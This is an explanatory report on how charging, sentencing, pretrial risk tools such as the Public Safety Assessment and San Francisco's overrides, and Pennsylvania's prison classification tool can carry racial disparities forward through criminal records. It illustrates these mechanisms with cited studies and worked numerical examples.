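The choice of controls can also change the measured trend. In 2005, the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* made the federal guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom. The Commission reported in 2010 that the gap between similar Black and white defendants had since grown from 5.5 to 23.3 per cent, and later revised the second figure to 19.5. Starr and Rehavi measured the gap from arrest and found no growth between 2003 and 2009. If anything, it narrowed slightly, though their estimate was imprecise.

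Starr and Rehavi's objection is sound, but it does not establish that the earlier decisions were unfair, and they do not claim to have proved discrimination. If prosecutors filed more serious charges against Black defendants because those defendants' conduct was more serious, a study that ignores the charge will overstate unequal treatment.

The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) recounts that evidence of discrimination in sentencing became much weaker once researchers in the 1970s began to account for offence severity and prior record. In 1982, the criminologist Alfred Blumstein calculated that the 1979 prison population would have been 42.7 per cent Black if its racial makeup had matched that of arrests for each type of crime. The actual figure was 48.3 per cent. As odds, these are 0.745 and 0.934, so arrests accounted for about 80 per cent of the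 disparity. Later estimates for 1979 to 2011 range from 70 to 80 per cent.

Most of the imprisonment gap was therefore already present at arrest, which limits how much of it prosecutors and judges could have created. But arrests reflect policing and criminal law as well as conduct, and the racial gaps in arrests and imprisonment matched more closely for homicide than for drug offences. The National Academies warns that studying any single stage may underestimate disparity that grows from one stage to the next.

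*Sentencing Add-Ons and Implications for Disparities in a Guidelines State* (Strange, Cochran and colleagues, 2021) tested one way this could happen. Florida adds up points for a defendant's offences and recommends state prison when the total passes 44. Prosecutors and judges can raise the total with add-ons, such as secondary charges or points for a gun or a victim's injury. The data covered 1,014,646 first felony convictions between 1994 and 2011.

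Add-ons made prison much more likely but did not explain the racial gap. Black defendants had 18 per cent higher odds of prison than white defendants with similar offences, and that figure barely changed when Strange and colleagues accounted for add-ons. White defendants were slightly more likely to have a secondary charge, at 53 per cent compared with 50 per cent of Black defendants. Some add-ons, particularly those that suggest a defendant is dangerous, affected sentences unequally by race. Starr and Rehavi's objection also applies to the 18 per cent figure, because the comparison held the main conviction offence constant.

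### How a sentence becomes a later input

A risk tool can include past sentences as a yes-or-no factor for whether the person has ever been to jail or prison. Arizona's pretrial manual has such a factor. A tool can also count prior prison commitments, the number of times a court has sent the person to prison. Each commitment counts even if another judge would have given probation for the same offence.

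Sentencing guidelines use a third form, prior-record points. The federal guidelines base most of these points on the length of past sentences: three for a term of more than 13 months, two for a shorter term of at least 60 days, and one for most others. Hale's probation for theft would earn one point, and his eight months in jail for robbery would earn two. If the judge had given him 45 days for the robbery, that sentence would have earned only one point.

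North Carolina instead scores the conviction. *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline* (Shaffer 2023) reports that a misdemeanour there adds one point, a low-level felony two, a mid-level felony four and a high-level felony six to ten. Hale would get four points if his robbery counted as a mid-level felony, compared with one for misdemeanour theft. The prosecutor's choice of charge can therefore change his score, while the harshness of the judge's sentence has no effect on it. The formula determines whether sentencing or charging disparities affect the record more.

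These points lengthen later sentences. In *Re-Punished for the Past*, the Sentencing Project, which campaigns for shorter sentences, examined people sentenced to ten years or more in Maryland, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Washington. Black people's criminal-record scores averaged 26 per cent higher than white people's, though their current offences were about equally severe. In Washington, however, the record scores were nearly equal. Because a long record helps to produce a long sentence, this group is unusual, and the 26 per cent figure may not hold for defendants in general.

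The report also cites sentencing research by the Robina Institute, which found that in Kansas, Minnesota, North Carolina and Washington, reliance on criminal records accounted for about half of the gap between Black and white defendants in how often they were sent to prison rather than supervised in the community.

The Sentencing Project reports that most states with sentencing guidelines discount or drop old convictions after a crime-free period, most commonly ten years. Someone who lives where police make many arrests is less likely to complete such a period than someone who behaves no better but lives where police make fewer.

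### The same offence three times

Suppose that everyone in two groups commits the same ambiguous offence three times. Officials record each offence as a felony with probability 0.5 in Group A and 0.4 in Group B, and otherwise as a misdemeanour. Each decision is independent of the others. The expected number of felony priors is three times the probability, or 1.5 and 1.2. The chance of having at least one is 1 minus the chance of escaping all three times:

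Group A: 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent

Group B: 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4 per cent

A tool that gives one point for each prior felony produces average scores 25 per cent higher in Group A, the same percentage difference as in the original probabilities. A tool that gives one point for having any prior felony produces average scores only 12 per cent higher, because it treats one felony and three felonies alike. The size of the difference changes with other cut-offs.

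| Felony priors after three offences | Group A | Group B | Group A compared with Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number | 1.5 | 1.2 | 25% higher |
| At least one | 87.5% | 78.4% | 12% higher |
| At least two | 50.0% | 35.2% | 42% higher |
| All three | 12.5% | 6.4% | 95% higher |

A rule that applies only to people with three felonies would affect nearly twice as many people in Group A as in the other group, although officials treated the groups only moderately differently in each case. Asking only whether someone has any felony narrows the gap here because most people in both groups have at least one. If the probabilities were 0.05 and 0.04, few people in either group would have a felony, and the same yes-or-no question would preserve almost all of the 25 per cent difference.

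The example has so far assumed that officials ignore the record when they decide how to treat the next offence. In practice, a prosecutor may be less inclined to question a serious charge against someone with a long record. Suppose that each felony prior raises the probability that officials record the next offence as a felony by 10 percentage points, in both groups. If *E*ₙ is the expected number of felony priors after *n* offences and *p* is the starting probability, then

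*E*ₙ₊₁ = 1.1 × *E*ₙ + *p*

After three offences, the average number of felonies is 1.655 in Group A and 1.324 in Group B, and the gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.33. The chance of having at least one felony does not change, because a record has no effect until a person has one. The effect is strongest among people with long records. Three felonies are now on the records of 21 per cent of Group A and 12 per cent of Group B, and this gap has widened from about 6 percentage points to 9.

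Officials in this example treat the same record the same way in both groups, and the gap still grows. If they gave less weight to Group A's records, the gap would grow more slowly or might shrink.

### Prosecutors who discount a record

Shaffer found a discount of this kind in North Carolina. In 2017, police in Alamance County arrested two men, whom she calls Cody and Darius, in separate cases of breaking and entering. Cody was white and Darius was Black. Each had one earlier conviction for breaking and entering and two for felony cocaine possession, and each faced eight to ten months in state prison. The prosecutor kept Cody's felony charge and reduced Darius's to a misdemeanour. Cody received eight months in prison and Darius received six months of probation.

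To find out whether this was typical, Shaffer analysed 336,141 felony cases from 2010 to 2019 and used court records back to 1995 to reconstruct each defendant's earlier felony convictions. The analysis left out murder, rape, kidnapping and drug trafficking. In simplified form, it estimated this equation:

prison = *b*₀ × white + *b*₁ × white × priors + *m*

Here "prison" is 1 if the court imposed at least six months and 0 otherwise, and "white" is 1 for white defendants and 0 for Black defendants. The term *m* is a baseline shared by everyone with the same prior points, class of arrest offence and year. The coefficient *b*₀ is the racial gap among people without a felony record, and *b*₁ is the extra effect of each prior conviction for white defendants.

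Among people without a record, the gap between Black and white defendants in the chance of prison was about a quarter of a percentage point and not statistically significant. Each additional low-level felony on the record raised that chance by 7.2 points for Black defendants and 9.0 points for white defendants. In the quarter of defendants with the longest records, who averaged four prior felonies, white defendants were 10 points more likely to go to prison than Black defendants with similar files. The difference in how much a record counted was similar in liberal and conservative counties, and in urban and rural ones.

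Black defendants' priors carried a smaller penalty, and the difference grew over the decade. Nearly all the growth came from convictions for possessing drugs or weapons, which usually begin with an officer's decision to stop someone. For property, violent and sex offences, which victims or witnesses more often report, the difference existed throughout but hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if officials had become more doubtful about records from police stops.

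The court data could not show whether prosecutors, judges or defence lawyers were responsible, so in 2020 Shaffer and two collaborators surveyed 203 prosecutors. They asked how far the prosecutors attributed racial gaps in sentencing to differences in conduct and how far to bias. Shaffer linked the answers to each prosecutor's past cases. The entire discount came from prosecutors who put more weight on bias. When prosecutors put more weight on conduct, Black and white defendants with similar charges and records went to prison at equal rates.

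Many of the prosecutors answered in the months after the murder of George Floyd, when some may have felt pressure to acknowledge bias. That pressure could have put some of them in the wrong group, but it could not have changed the cases they had already handled.

Weak evidence alone would not explain why only one group of prosecutors produced the discount. If the evidence is weaker when police arrest Black people who have records, prosecutors may reduce the charges because they could not prove them. But the state assigns cases almost at random, so prosecutors with different beliefs should receive similar ones.

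Shaffer estimated that if North Carolina courts had imprisoned Black defendants at the same rate as white defendants with similar files in 2019, 696 more Black people with prior felonies would have gone to prison, an increase of 26 per cent. Black North Carolinians were already 3.8 times as likely as white North Carolinians to receive a prison sentence, and this change would have raised the ratio to 4.6, an increase of about 20 per cent. The state could also have equalised treatment by sending fewer white defendants to prison, which would not have increased the number of Black people sent there.

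The study cannot show whether the discount was the right size. If Black defendants' records overstated what they had done, prosecutors may have corrected for this fully or only in part. If the records were accurate, prosecutors were treating white defendants too harshly or Black defendants too leniently. Shaffer found that prior convictions predicted rearrest more strongly for white defendants. This suggests that Black defendants' records were less predictive of future conduct, though rearrest also depends on police decisions.

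The files Shaffer reconstructed also lacked most misdemeanours and all convictions from other states. Where official prior points were available, their correlation with the reconstructed measure was 0.7.

Most risk tools give a conviction the same number of points whatever the person's race, which is the hypothetical rule in Shaffer's estimate for 2019. But the discount can still lower scores, because a prosecutor's leniency changes the record. For example, Darius left court with a new misdemeanour and Cody with a new felony.

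If the worked example uses Shaffer's figures of 7.2 points per prior for Group A and 9.0 for Group B instead of the 10-point increase, the gap in expected felony priors is 0.30, the same as when officials ignored the record. This is only a rough illustration, because Shaffer measured prison sentences rather than felony convictions. A discount of that size for Group A would cancel the growth in the gap that the record otherwise causes, but would not remove the gap that began with the charges.

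### Worse pleas from a race-blind prosecutor

Shaffer's results depend on prosecutors knowing the defendant's race. Lu and Mungan (2026) theorize in *Contagious Discrimination* that discrimination by police can lead to worse plea deals for Black defendants even if prosecutors and judges are completely race-blind. They call discrimination contagious when it spreads from one institution to another that does not discriminate.

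The reasoning is that a defendant who pleads guilty gives up a clean record, which is valuable because employers and others shun people with convictions. A clean record is worth less to defendants who expect police to arrest them again soon, since they may lose it anyway. They therefore have less reason to hold out for an acquittal and will accept a harsher plea deal.

Lu and Mungan model this over two periods. In each period, police charge a person with probability *p*, which is higher for the group they discriminate against. A court convicts at trial with probability *q*, which is the same for everyone. Conviction brings a penalty *z*, and having a record brings stigma *s* in each period. The prosecutor offers the harshest plea deal the defendant will accept.

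1. In the second period, someone with a clean record expects a cost of *pq*(*s* + *z*), because a cost arises only if police charge them and a court convicts.
2. Someone who already has a record bears the stigma in any case and expects a cost of *s* + *pqz*.
3. The difference, (1 − *pq*)*s*, is what a clean record is worth in the second period. It falls as *p* rises.
4. In the first period, the defendant compares a plea with a trial. The harshest acceptable sentence is *qz* − (1 − *q*)*s* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *pq*)*s*.

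The last expression is the sentence the defendant expects from a trial, minus the concessions the prosecutor must make because a plea forfeits the chance of a clean record, now and in the second period. The second-period concession is smaller when *p* is larger, so people who expect more arrests accept longer sentences. The prosecutor needs to know how bad an offer the defendant will accept, but not the defendant's race.

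As an example with invented numbers, suppose the penalty at trial is 36 months, the chance of conviction is one half, and the stigma is as bad as 12 months in prison. If police charge white people with probability 0.2 and Black people with probability 0.4 in each period, the plea offers are 6.6 months for white defendants and 7.2 months for Black defendants.

The effect is limited in this two-period version. The gap between the plea offers equals *q*(1 − *q*)*s* multiplied by the difference in *p*. Because *q*(1 − *q*) is at most one quarter, a difference in *p* of 0.2 produces a gap of at most 5 per cent of the stigma cost. The gap could be larger if people looked further ahead.

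Lu and Mungan assume that a record does not change a person's chance of being charged or convicted again, and that a second conviction adds no stigma. These assumptions isolate the mechanism but leave out most of what makes records build up. Suppose a record also lengthens any later sentence by an amount *e*, as sentencing guidelines do. A clean record is then worth *s* + *pq*(*e* − *s*) in the second period. If *e* is larger than *s*, which could easily be the case where guidelines add years for a prior record, that value rises with *p* and the prediction reverses. People who expect more arrests then have more to lose from a first conviction and should hold out for better terms.

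No one has yet tested the theory directly. Lu and Mungan cite a 2014 study by Kutateladze and colleagues, which found that Black and Hispanic defendants were more likely than white defendants with similar charges and records to receive plea offers that included jail or prison. That fits the theory, but differences in pretrial detention or access to private lawyers could produce the same result. In San Francisco, Owens and colleagues found that plea bargaining did not change the racial gap.

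The mechanism can work even if police do not discriminate, as long as defendants believe they do. Lu and Mungan therefore recommend more open data on arrests as well as police reform. They also suggest standard sentence reductions for guilty pleas, which would give prosecutors less room to base offers on the smallest reduction a defendant will accept.

### A risk score at sentencing

A 2010 Pennsylvania law required the state's Commission on Sentencing to produce a risk instrument for judges to use in choosing a sentence, and the commission adopted one in 2019. The instrument assigns points for factors including age, sex, the type of offence in the current conviction, and the number and types of past convictions. The score does not set the sentence, but an unusually low or high score triggers a recommendation that the judge obtain more information about the defendant before deciding.

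A past conviction can therefore count twice at the same hearing, because Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for people with longer records and the instrument uses the same convictions to estimate risk. Among people sentenced to ten years or more in the state, The Sentencing Project found that Black people's record scores averaged 46 per cent higher than white people's, while their current offences were slightly less severe. In 2023, the commission reduced the weight its guidelines give to criminal records.

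The instrument scores convictions instead of past prison terms, so a longer sentence does not directly raise a defendant's next score. It can still raise the score indirectly, through other tools. Suppose a high score leads a judge to ask for a fuller report, and the report persuades her to choose jail over probation. If police arrest the defendant again, a pretrial tool that counts earlier incarceration will add a point, which may help keep him in jail before trial. Research reviewed by Lu and Mungan finds that detained defendants plead guilty more often than similar defendants who are released. A guilty plea would give him another conviction, which Pennsylvania's instrument would count at his next sentencing.

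Officials can interrupt this sequence at several points. The judge may find a reason in the report for a lighter sentence, a magistrate may release the defendant despite the score, and a prosecutor may drop the new charge. The person will also be older by then, and the instrument gives older people fewer points.

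## How pretrial risk tools count charges that are not proven

A pretrial tool may score the charge behind a new arrest within hours, before any plea or verdict, and a court may also apply a separate rule to that charge. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a useful example because its point values are public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 US jurisdictions.

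### Where the points come from

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) predicts whether a person awaiting trial will miss a court date, whether police will arrest them again, and whether police will arrest them for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), a project that helps courts use the tool, lists nine factors the PSA uses. The points below come from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

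| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent charge | – | – | 2 |
| Current violent charge and aged 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Past felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Past conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Past violent convictions | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
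| Missed court in past two years | 2 (4 if more than once) | 1 (2 if more than once) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

The tool converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. It converts the violence points into a yes-or-no violence flag, which is "yes" at four or more points.

The current charge therefore counts only towards the violence flag, not the missed-court or new-arrest score. A violent charge adds two of the four points needed for the flag. On the night of the phone incident, Hale gets no violence points if the officer books him for theft and two if the officer books him for robbery, which is not enough for a flag. Five years later, the Hale with a robbery conviction starts with two violence points, one for having a conviction and one for its being violent. A second robbery booking would raise the flag, but a shoplifting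 booking would not. Without a violent current charge, a person can reach four points only with a pending charge and at least three violent convictions.

A violent charge counts even if it is not the main one. Under the Arizona Courts manual, staff check every charge from the arrest and answer yes if any is on the local violent list, even if it is a misdemeanour and the most serious charge is a non-violent felony. If an officer adds one misdemeanour assault charge to a felony theft booking, the defendant gets two more violence points.

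Pending charges are also unproven, and they affect all three predictions. A charge counts as pending if the person was out of jail awaiting trial on it when the alleged new offence took place. It adds three points to the new-arrest score, more than any other factor, while a felony conviction adds only one. Some evidence supports giving pending charges weight. Skog and Lacoe (2021), in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, followed 9,881 cases in which the defendant was released before trial. Police rearrested 67 per cent of people with a pending charge and 51 per cent of those without one.

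### San Francisco's overrides

A PSA score does not recommend anything by itself. San Francisco adopted the tool in May 2016, and local officials wrote a table to turn its scores into recommendations. They also added charge-based overrides, which are rules that raise a recommendation because of the current charge, whatever the risk score. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, describe the procedure:

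1. Staff work out the two scores and the violence flag.
2. They check for an exclusion. Booking charges such as murder, robbery, carjacking and felony domestic violence lead straight to "Release Not Recommended". A violent charge together with a violence flag has the same effect, as does extradition for the current offence.
3. If no exclusion applies, they look up the two scores in the table. It gives one of four levels: release with court reminders but no active supervision, minimum supervision with two phone calls a week, case management with four check-ins a week, or "Release Not Recommended".
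4. They raise the result by one level if the booking charge is on a second list, which includes arson, use of a weapon and misdemeanour domestic violence. They also raise it if the person has a violence flag but the current charge is not violent.

Suppose police arrest a 41-year-old man who once served a jail sentence for a misdemeanour and has never missed court. His conviction gives him one missed-court point, which converts to a score of 2. The conviction and the jail sentence together give him three new-arrest points, which convert to a score of 3. He has one violence point, which is too few for a flag.

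If the officer books him for theft, the table recommends release with no active supervision. For misdemeanour domestic violence, step 4 raises that to minimum supervision, and for robbery, step 2 changes it to "Release Not Recommended". His two scores are the same in all three cases, and he never has a flag, because a violent charge would bring him to only three violence points. Hale, a man of thirty with no record, would also receive "Release Not Recommended" after a robbery booking, although he has the lowest possible score on both scales.

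The Montana Court Administrator's Office's *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (2026) is a sample report on a person with the same record and scores who was arrested for theft and trespass. It gives the person a 75 per cent chance of avoiding a new arrest and a 96 per cent chance of avoiding a new arrest for a violent offence, and it suggests passive monitoring.

Officials may want an override because of the harm a mistake could do, even when a mistake is unlikely. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives the example of a person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge. The PSA would score that person very low, and many places do not want the score alone to decide the conditions of release. Lum and colleagues accept that judges may set stricter conditions for serious charges, but they worry that a judge who sees the override inside a risk tool's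 recommendation may mistake this policy choice for a measurement of risk.

A violent booking charge carries some information about risk. Skog and Lacoe found that, among people released in San Francisco, 31 per cent of those booked on a violent charge were arrested for a new violent offence, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The difference remained after they accounted for the other factors in the violence flag. This supports giving points for a violent charge more than it supports an exclusion, which bypasses the score and treats a first-time arrestee like someone with several violent convictions.

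Between 2016 and 2019, the overrides changed the recommendation for 26 per cent of the people released before trial and 33 per cent of those held throughout. The city also added offences to the exclusion list in 2017 and 2019, mostly for gun possession. Judges detained the person at or before the first court hearing in 73 per cent of the cases marked "Release Not Recommended". The recommendation did not necessarily cause these detentions, because a judge who saw a robbery charge might have refused release without it.

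### The same assessments with conviction charges

Lum and colleagues studied how often San Francisco's recommendations depended on charges that never led to a conviction. The Public Defender's Office had kept scans of its clients' PSA forms from mid-2016 to mid-2017. The researchers typed the forms into a spreadsheet, removed duplicates and incomplete records, and matched 1,916 assessments to court files showing the outcome of each charge.

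The researchers then wrote a program that followed the city's rules. Given the original booking charges, it made the same recommendation as the staff in 97.4 per cent of cases. Most of the disagreements came from one cell of the table, where the recommendation depended on whether the person was charged with a felony or a violent misdemeanour. Staff seem to have interpreted this instruction differently. They also disagreed about whether an imitation gun counted as a weapon.

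Finally, they reran the program using only the charges from that arrest on which the person was convicted. The scores for missed court dates and new arrests stayed the same because neither uses the current charge, so any change had to come from the violence flag, the overrides or that one cell. The results cover only assessments in which every charge had been settled, which were 88.3 per cent of the total.

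When conviction charges were used instead of booking charges, the share of cases with an exclusion fell from 29.4 to 8.7 per cent, the share with a one-level increase fell from 23.7 to 9.1 per cent, and the share with a violence flag fell from 20.2 to 9.3 per cent. In 27.4 per cent of cases, the recommendation had been stricter than it would have been with the conviction charges alone.

Lum and colleagues call an exclusion or flag unwarranted if the booking charges trigger it but the conviction charges would not. They compared Black defendants with everyone else because the court files recorded other groups inconsistently. For example, people recorded as Hispanic at least once were listed as white in over a third of their records on average.

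| Share of cases | Black defendants | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion, using booking charges | 33.9% | 25.9% |
| Exclusion, using conviction charges | 9.7% | 7.9% |
| Unwarranted exclusion | 24.5% | 18.1% |
| Unwarranted one-level increase | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Unwarranted violence flag | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| Stricter final recommendation | 27.2% | 27.5% |

The racial gap in exclusions was 8 percentage points with booking charges and about 2 points with conviction charges. The table gives little sign that police booked Black suspects on weaker evidence. Of the Black defendants with an exclusion at booking, 72 per cent would have lost it under their conviction charges, compared with 70 per cent of other defendants. Black defendants had more unwarranted exclusions mainly because more of them had exclusions at booking. This fits Owens and colleagues' finding that Black suspects in San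 Francisco were booked on more severe charges, whatever the cause.

### Why the recommendations rose equally

Black defendants had more unwarranted exclusions and flags, but unproven charges did not make their final recommendations stricter more often than other people's. This is because of a ceiling effect, in which a recommendation already at the highest level cannot go higher.

Suppose that 24 of every 100 Black defendants and 18 of every 100 other defendants have an unwarranted exclusion. If the table would have put 8 of those 24 Black defendants and 2 of those 18 other defendants at "Release Not Recommended" anyway, the exclusion changes the recommendation for 16 of every 100 people in each group.

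An unwarranted exclusion can also make no difference to the recommendation for people one level below the top. Someone whose scores lead to case management may be booked on an exclusion charge and convicted of an offence on the list that raises the recommendation by one level. Either charge raises the recommendation to the top level.

In the San Francisco data, Black defendants were more likely to be in the top two levels before staff applied any override. Those starting levels came from the missed-court and new-arrest scores, which depend largely on the prior record. This existing disparity partly explains why the effect on recommendations was equal. On a scale from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), the average recommendation with booking charges was 3.1 for Black defendants and 2.9 for others. With conviction charges, the averages were 2.6 and 2.4. Removing the unproven charges lowered recommendations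 for both groups by about half a level but did not change the gap between them.

The result might not hold in a county with a more lenient table. If fewer combinations of scores led to the top levels, more people would be below those levels and could still move up, so the racial difference in exclusions could affect the final recommendation. Lum and colleagues warn that a reform meant to release more people could create a racial gap in this way.

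The sample also limits the comparison's precision. The published percentages imply roughly 740 Black defendants and 950 others. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in unwarranted exclusions with groups of that size, but the study could have missed a gap of about four percentage points in final recommendations. Judges also saw the exclusions and flags on the assessment form, so an unwarranted flag might influence a judge even when the recommendation is already at its maximum. Lum and colleagues had no data on the judges' decisions.

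### Convictions as a yardstick

The finding that 27.4 per cent of recommendations were too strict holds only if conviction charges are the right charges to use. Lum and colleagues chose them as the best measure available and acknowledge that these charges can be wrong in either direction.

Conviction charges may not reveal all overbooking, which is booking people on charges more serious than the facts support. An inflated charge can lead to an inflated plea because bargaining often starts from that charge and because detention makes a guilty plea more likely. If an inflated robbery charge leads to a recommendation against release, and the defendant pleads guilty to robbery to get out of jail, the study counts the original booking as justified.

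An accurate booking charge can also look inflated when compared with the conviction charge. A jury may acquit someone who did commit the offence, and a prosecutor may accept a plea to theft from someone who committed robbery. An arrest requires only probable cause, so many accurate charges will never be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Some defendants in the study also settled several cases in one deal and pleaded guilty only to charges from a different arrest than the one staff had scored. The researchers counted them as having no conviction charges in the scored case. Excluding these people made the effects smaller but left the pattern the same.

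The sample came from one city's pilot and may not include every assessment from that period. One of the authors, Chesa Boudin, was a public defender in the office that supplied the forms. He had just become San Francisco's elected District Attorney when his two co-authors' research group announced the paper (HRDAG, 2020). The validation check makes errors in applying the city's rules unlikely. Calling a charge unwarranted because it did not end in a conviction is more debatable. If prosecutors bargain away many well-founded charges, the true share would be below 27 per cent.

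### Why tools do not wait

Courts cannot base release decisions on conviction charges, because the pretrial period is over by the time a person is convicted. The realistic alternative is the filed charge, but prosecutors in San Francisco took about 48 hours after booking to decide what to file, and staff had to complete the PSA sooner. For people eligible for release before their first hearing, the deadline was once 18 hours after the jail confirmed their identity. It fell to eight hours in January 2020, after a federal lawsuit over the city's bail practices.

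One purpose of the tool is to get low-risk people out of jail quickly. If staff waited for the prosecutor, everyone would spend about two days in jail, including people whom the table would release with only court reminders. Using the booking charge avoids that wait, but it may keep people with inflated charges in jail. A defence lawyer could in principle challenge a doubtful charge before staff score it, but Lum and colleagues point out that police usually have not written their report by then.

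Staff can score the charge at booking and correct it later. The Arizona Courts manual tells them to update the assessment if a prosecutor changes a charge from violent to non-violent, or the reverse. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* likewise says staff must correct the record when charges change and, where applicable, send out a new report. This helps if the prosecutor acts within days and the judge reviews the new score, but not if the charge fails at trial months later. It would also change few scores in a place like the county that Baughman and colleagues studied, where prosecutors mostly filed charges about as severe as those the police recommended.

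### Current rules and use

Arnold Ventures no longer recommends a procedure like San Francisco's. The Release Conditions Matrix, which replaced that procedure, has no "Release Not Recommended" level. A judge first decides under state law whether to release the person, and consults the matrix only to choose the conditions. APPR says a matrix should not contain "bump-ups", its name for automatic increases, and prohibits overrides to the PSA's scoring.

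The current charge still counts towards the violence flag. A local matrix may also include guidance on serious charges, for example that judges should consider the highest level of supervision for certain violent offences regardless of the score. APPR advises keeping such exceptions few, because otherwise they "may overshadow the rule". This kind of guidance gives judges more discretion than San Francisco's exclusion did, but a robbery booking could still move a low-scoring person to the strictest conditions.

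Local jurisdictions have not always followed the national advice. San Francisco was still using its older table in 2021. Utah also attached consequences to particular charges, using the state's own "Step Up" and "Hold or Max Condition" offence lists in its scoring guide (Utah Courts, 2018).

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, and many counties elsewhere use it. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* reports hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. In San Francisco, the nonprofit SF Pretrial completed 8,134 assessments in 2025, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026). The court objected to the nonprofit's record-keeping and decided to move pretrial services to the Adult Probation Department. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reported in *S.F.’s trailblazing pretrial program is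 closing. Its replacement isn’t ready* that by September 2026 the nonprofit had stopped taking new clients and its replacement was not ready.

Many other pretrial tools use the current charge. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a database built by researchers and activists critical of such tools, lists it as a factor in 33 of 53 tools. The database does not cover every tool in the country or track every change in how places use them, and it counts each tool once, whether one county or four states use it. The charge may still affect decisions made with the other 20 tools, because a county can include it in the table that turns scores into recommendations. If a county uses the charge in both the score and the table, as San Francisco did, the same unproven charge can count twice.

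## How prisons use offence severity to set custody levels

After a court has settled the charges and imposed a sentence, prison staff grade the offence again as part of custody classification, the process of deciding how closely to supervise a prisoner and what kind of institution to hold them in. In the federal system and in Pennsylvania, staff add up points for items such as the current offence, criminal history, past escapes and behaviour in custody.

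### What a custody level changes

Under the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Inmate Security Designation and Custody Classification* (2019), most federal prisons have a security level of minimum, low, medium or high, depending on features such as fences, towers and staff numbers. Each prisoner also has one of four custody levels. Someone with "community" custody may live outside the perimeter and join programmes in the community, while someone with "out" custody may work outside the perimeter if staff check on him at least every two hours. A prisoner with "in" custody may take any regular job inside the perimeter but none outside it. "Maximum" custody restricts the housing and work of people whom staff consider assaultive, disruptive or likely to escape.

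In Pennsylvania, a prisoner's custody level affects their daily living conditions, distance from home and access to programmes, according to *Carceral AI is here. It's time to fight back*, an Inquest article by critics of prison algorithms.

Custody level may also affect a prisoner's disciplinary record and chances of parole. *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* (2021) cites a study by Worrall and Morris that found a strong correlation between custody level and the number of rule violations on a prisoner's record, and one by Vîlcică that found that prisoners who had visits were more likely to get parole. Neither correlation establishes a cause. Stricter units may provoke or record more misconduct, but they may also hold more people who would break rules anywhere. Prisoners with regular visitors may have more family support, which could itself help them at a parole hearing.

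### Pennsylvania's confidential tool

The Pennsylvania Department of Corrections introduced the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool (PACT) in 1991 to standardise custody decisions. It is separate from the instrument that the state's judges use at sentencing, and it is meant to predict how people will behave in prison. The department keeps the scoring rules confidential. Vanessa Massaro, Swarup Dhar, Darakhshan Mir and Nathan Ryan, a research group at Bucknell University, used the department's redacted documents to work out the procedure:

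1. Staff score each new prisoner. The inputs include the severity of the current offence, criminal history, escapes, age and a rating called "institutional adjustment".
2. The total gives a custody level: 1 for community corrections, 2 for minimum, 3 for medium, 4 for close and 5 for maximum.
3. Staff may override the level. An administrative override is mandatory under a law or policy, while a discretionary one reflects circumstances that the form leaves out.
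4. Staff reclassify the prisoner every year with a variant of the tool that takes account of disciplinary reports, and they may override that result too.

The biggest change in supervision comes between levels 3 and 4. The department's manual requires "frequent, direct supervision" at level 3 and continuous supervision at level 4. Newly arrived prisoners go to level 4 until staff classify them.

### Rebuilding the tool from its results

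The Bucknell group obtained data on 146,793 people who were in the state's prisons in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012 or 2017. *Analyzing a Carceral Algorithm used by the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections* (2021) reports racial bias in PACT and many errors and omissions in the records.

To see which inputs mattered, the group tried to reproduce PACT's decisions for people imprisoned in 2017. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. Their main model predicted with about 83 per cent accuracy whether a new prisoner would start at a high custody level (4 or 5) or a low one (2 or 3).

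According to *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool*, each extra point of institutional adjustment multiplied the odds of high custody by 2.09. One more point would raise an even chance of high custody to about 68 per cent. Five or more recorded escapes multiplied the odds by about four, but very few people had that many.

Black prisoners were much more likely than other prisoners to start in high custody, even after the model accounted for offence, record and adjustment score. The comparison group included Hispanic and other non-white prisoners, and the researchers expect that comparing Black prisoners only with white ones would have produced a larger gap. Women and people over 45 were much less likely to be in high custody.

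At the annual review, each additional disciplinary report multiplied the odds of high custody by about 3.5. The study suggests that staff may give Black prisoners these reports more readily, but it does not test this. If higher custody also leads to more reports, as Worrall and Morris's correlation might indicate, an early placement in high custody could help keep someone there for years.

Dhar, Massaro and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Criminal Justice Algorithms*, simulated repeated classifications with PACT to study how uncertainty builds up. Dhar's later thesis, *Algorithmic Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2022), concluded that PACT was partly arbitrary and failed to meet the thesis's definitions of fairness by age, gender and race. Those definitions can identify unequal results, but they can't show whether offence severity or some other input caused them.

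### Why severity had little effect

The rebuilt models offer little evidence that offence severity carries racial disparity into Pennsylvania's custody levels. The offence gravity score, the prior record score and the number of earlier prison commitments had little effect in most of the models. Prisoners in high and low custody also had similar averages on all three measures. The gravity score was statistically significant in the model of initial placement in maximum security, but only 51 people in the complete records were at that level.

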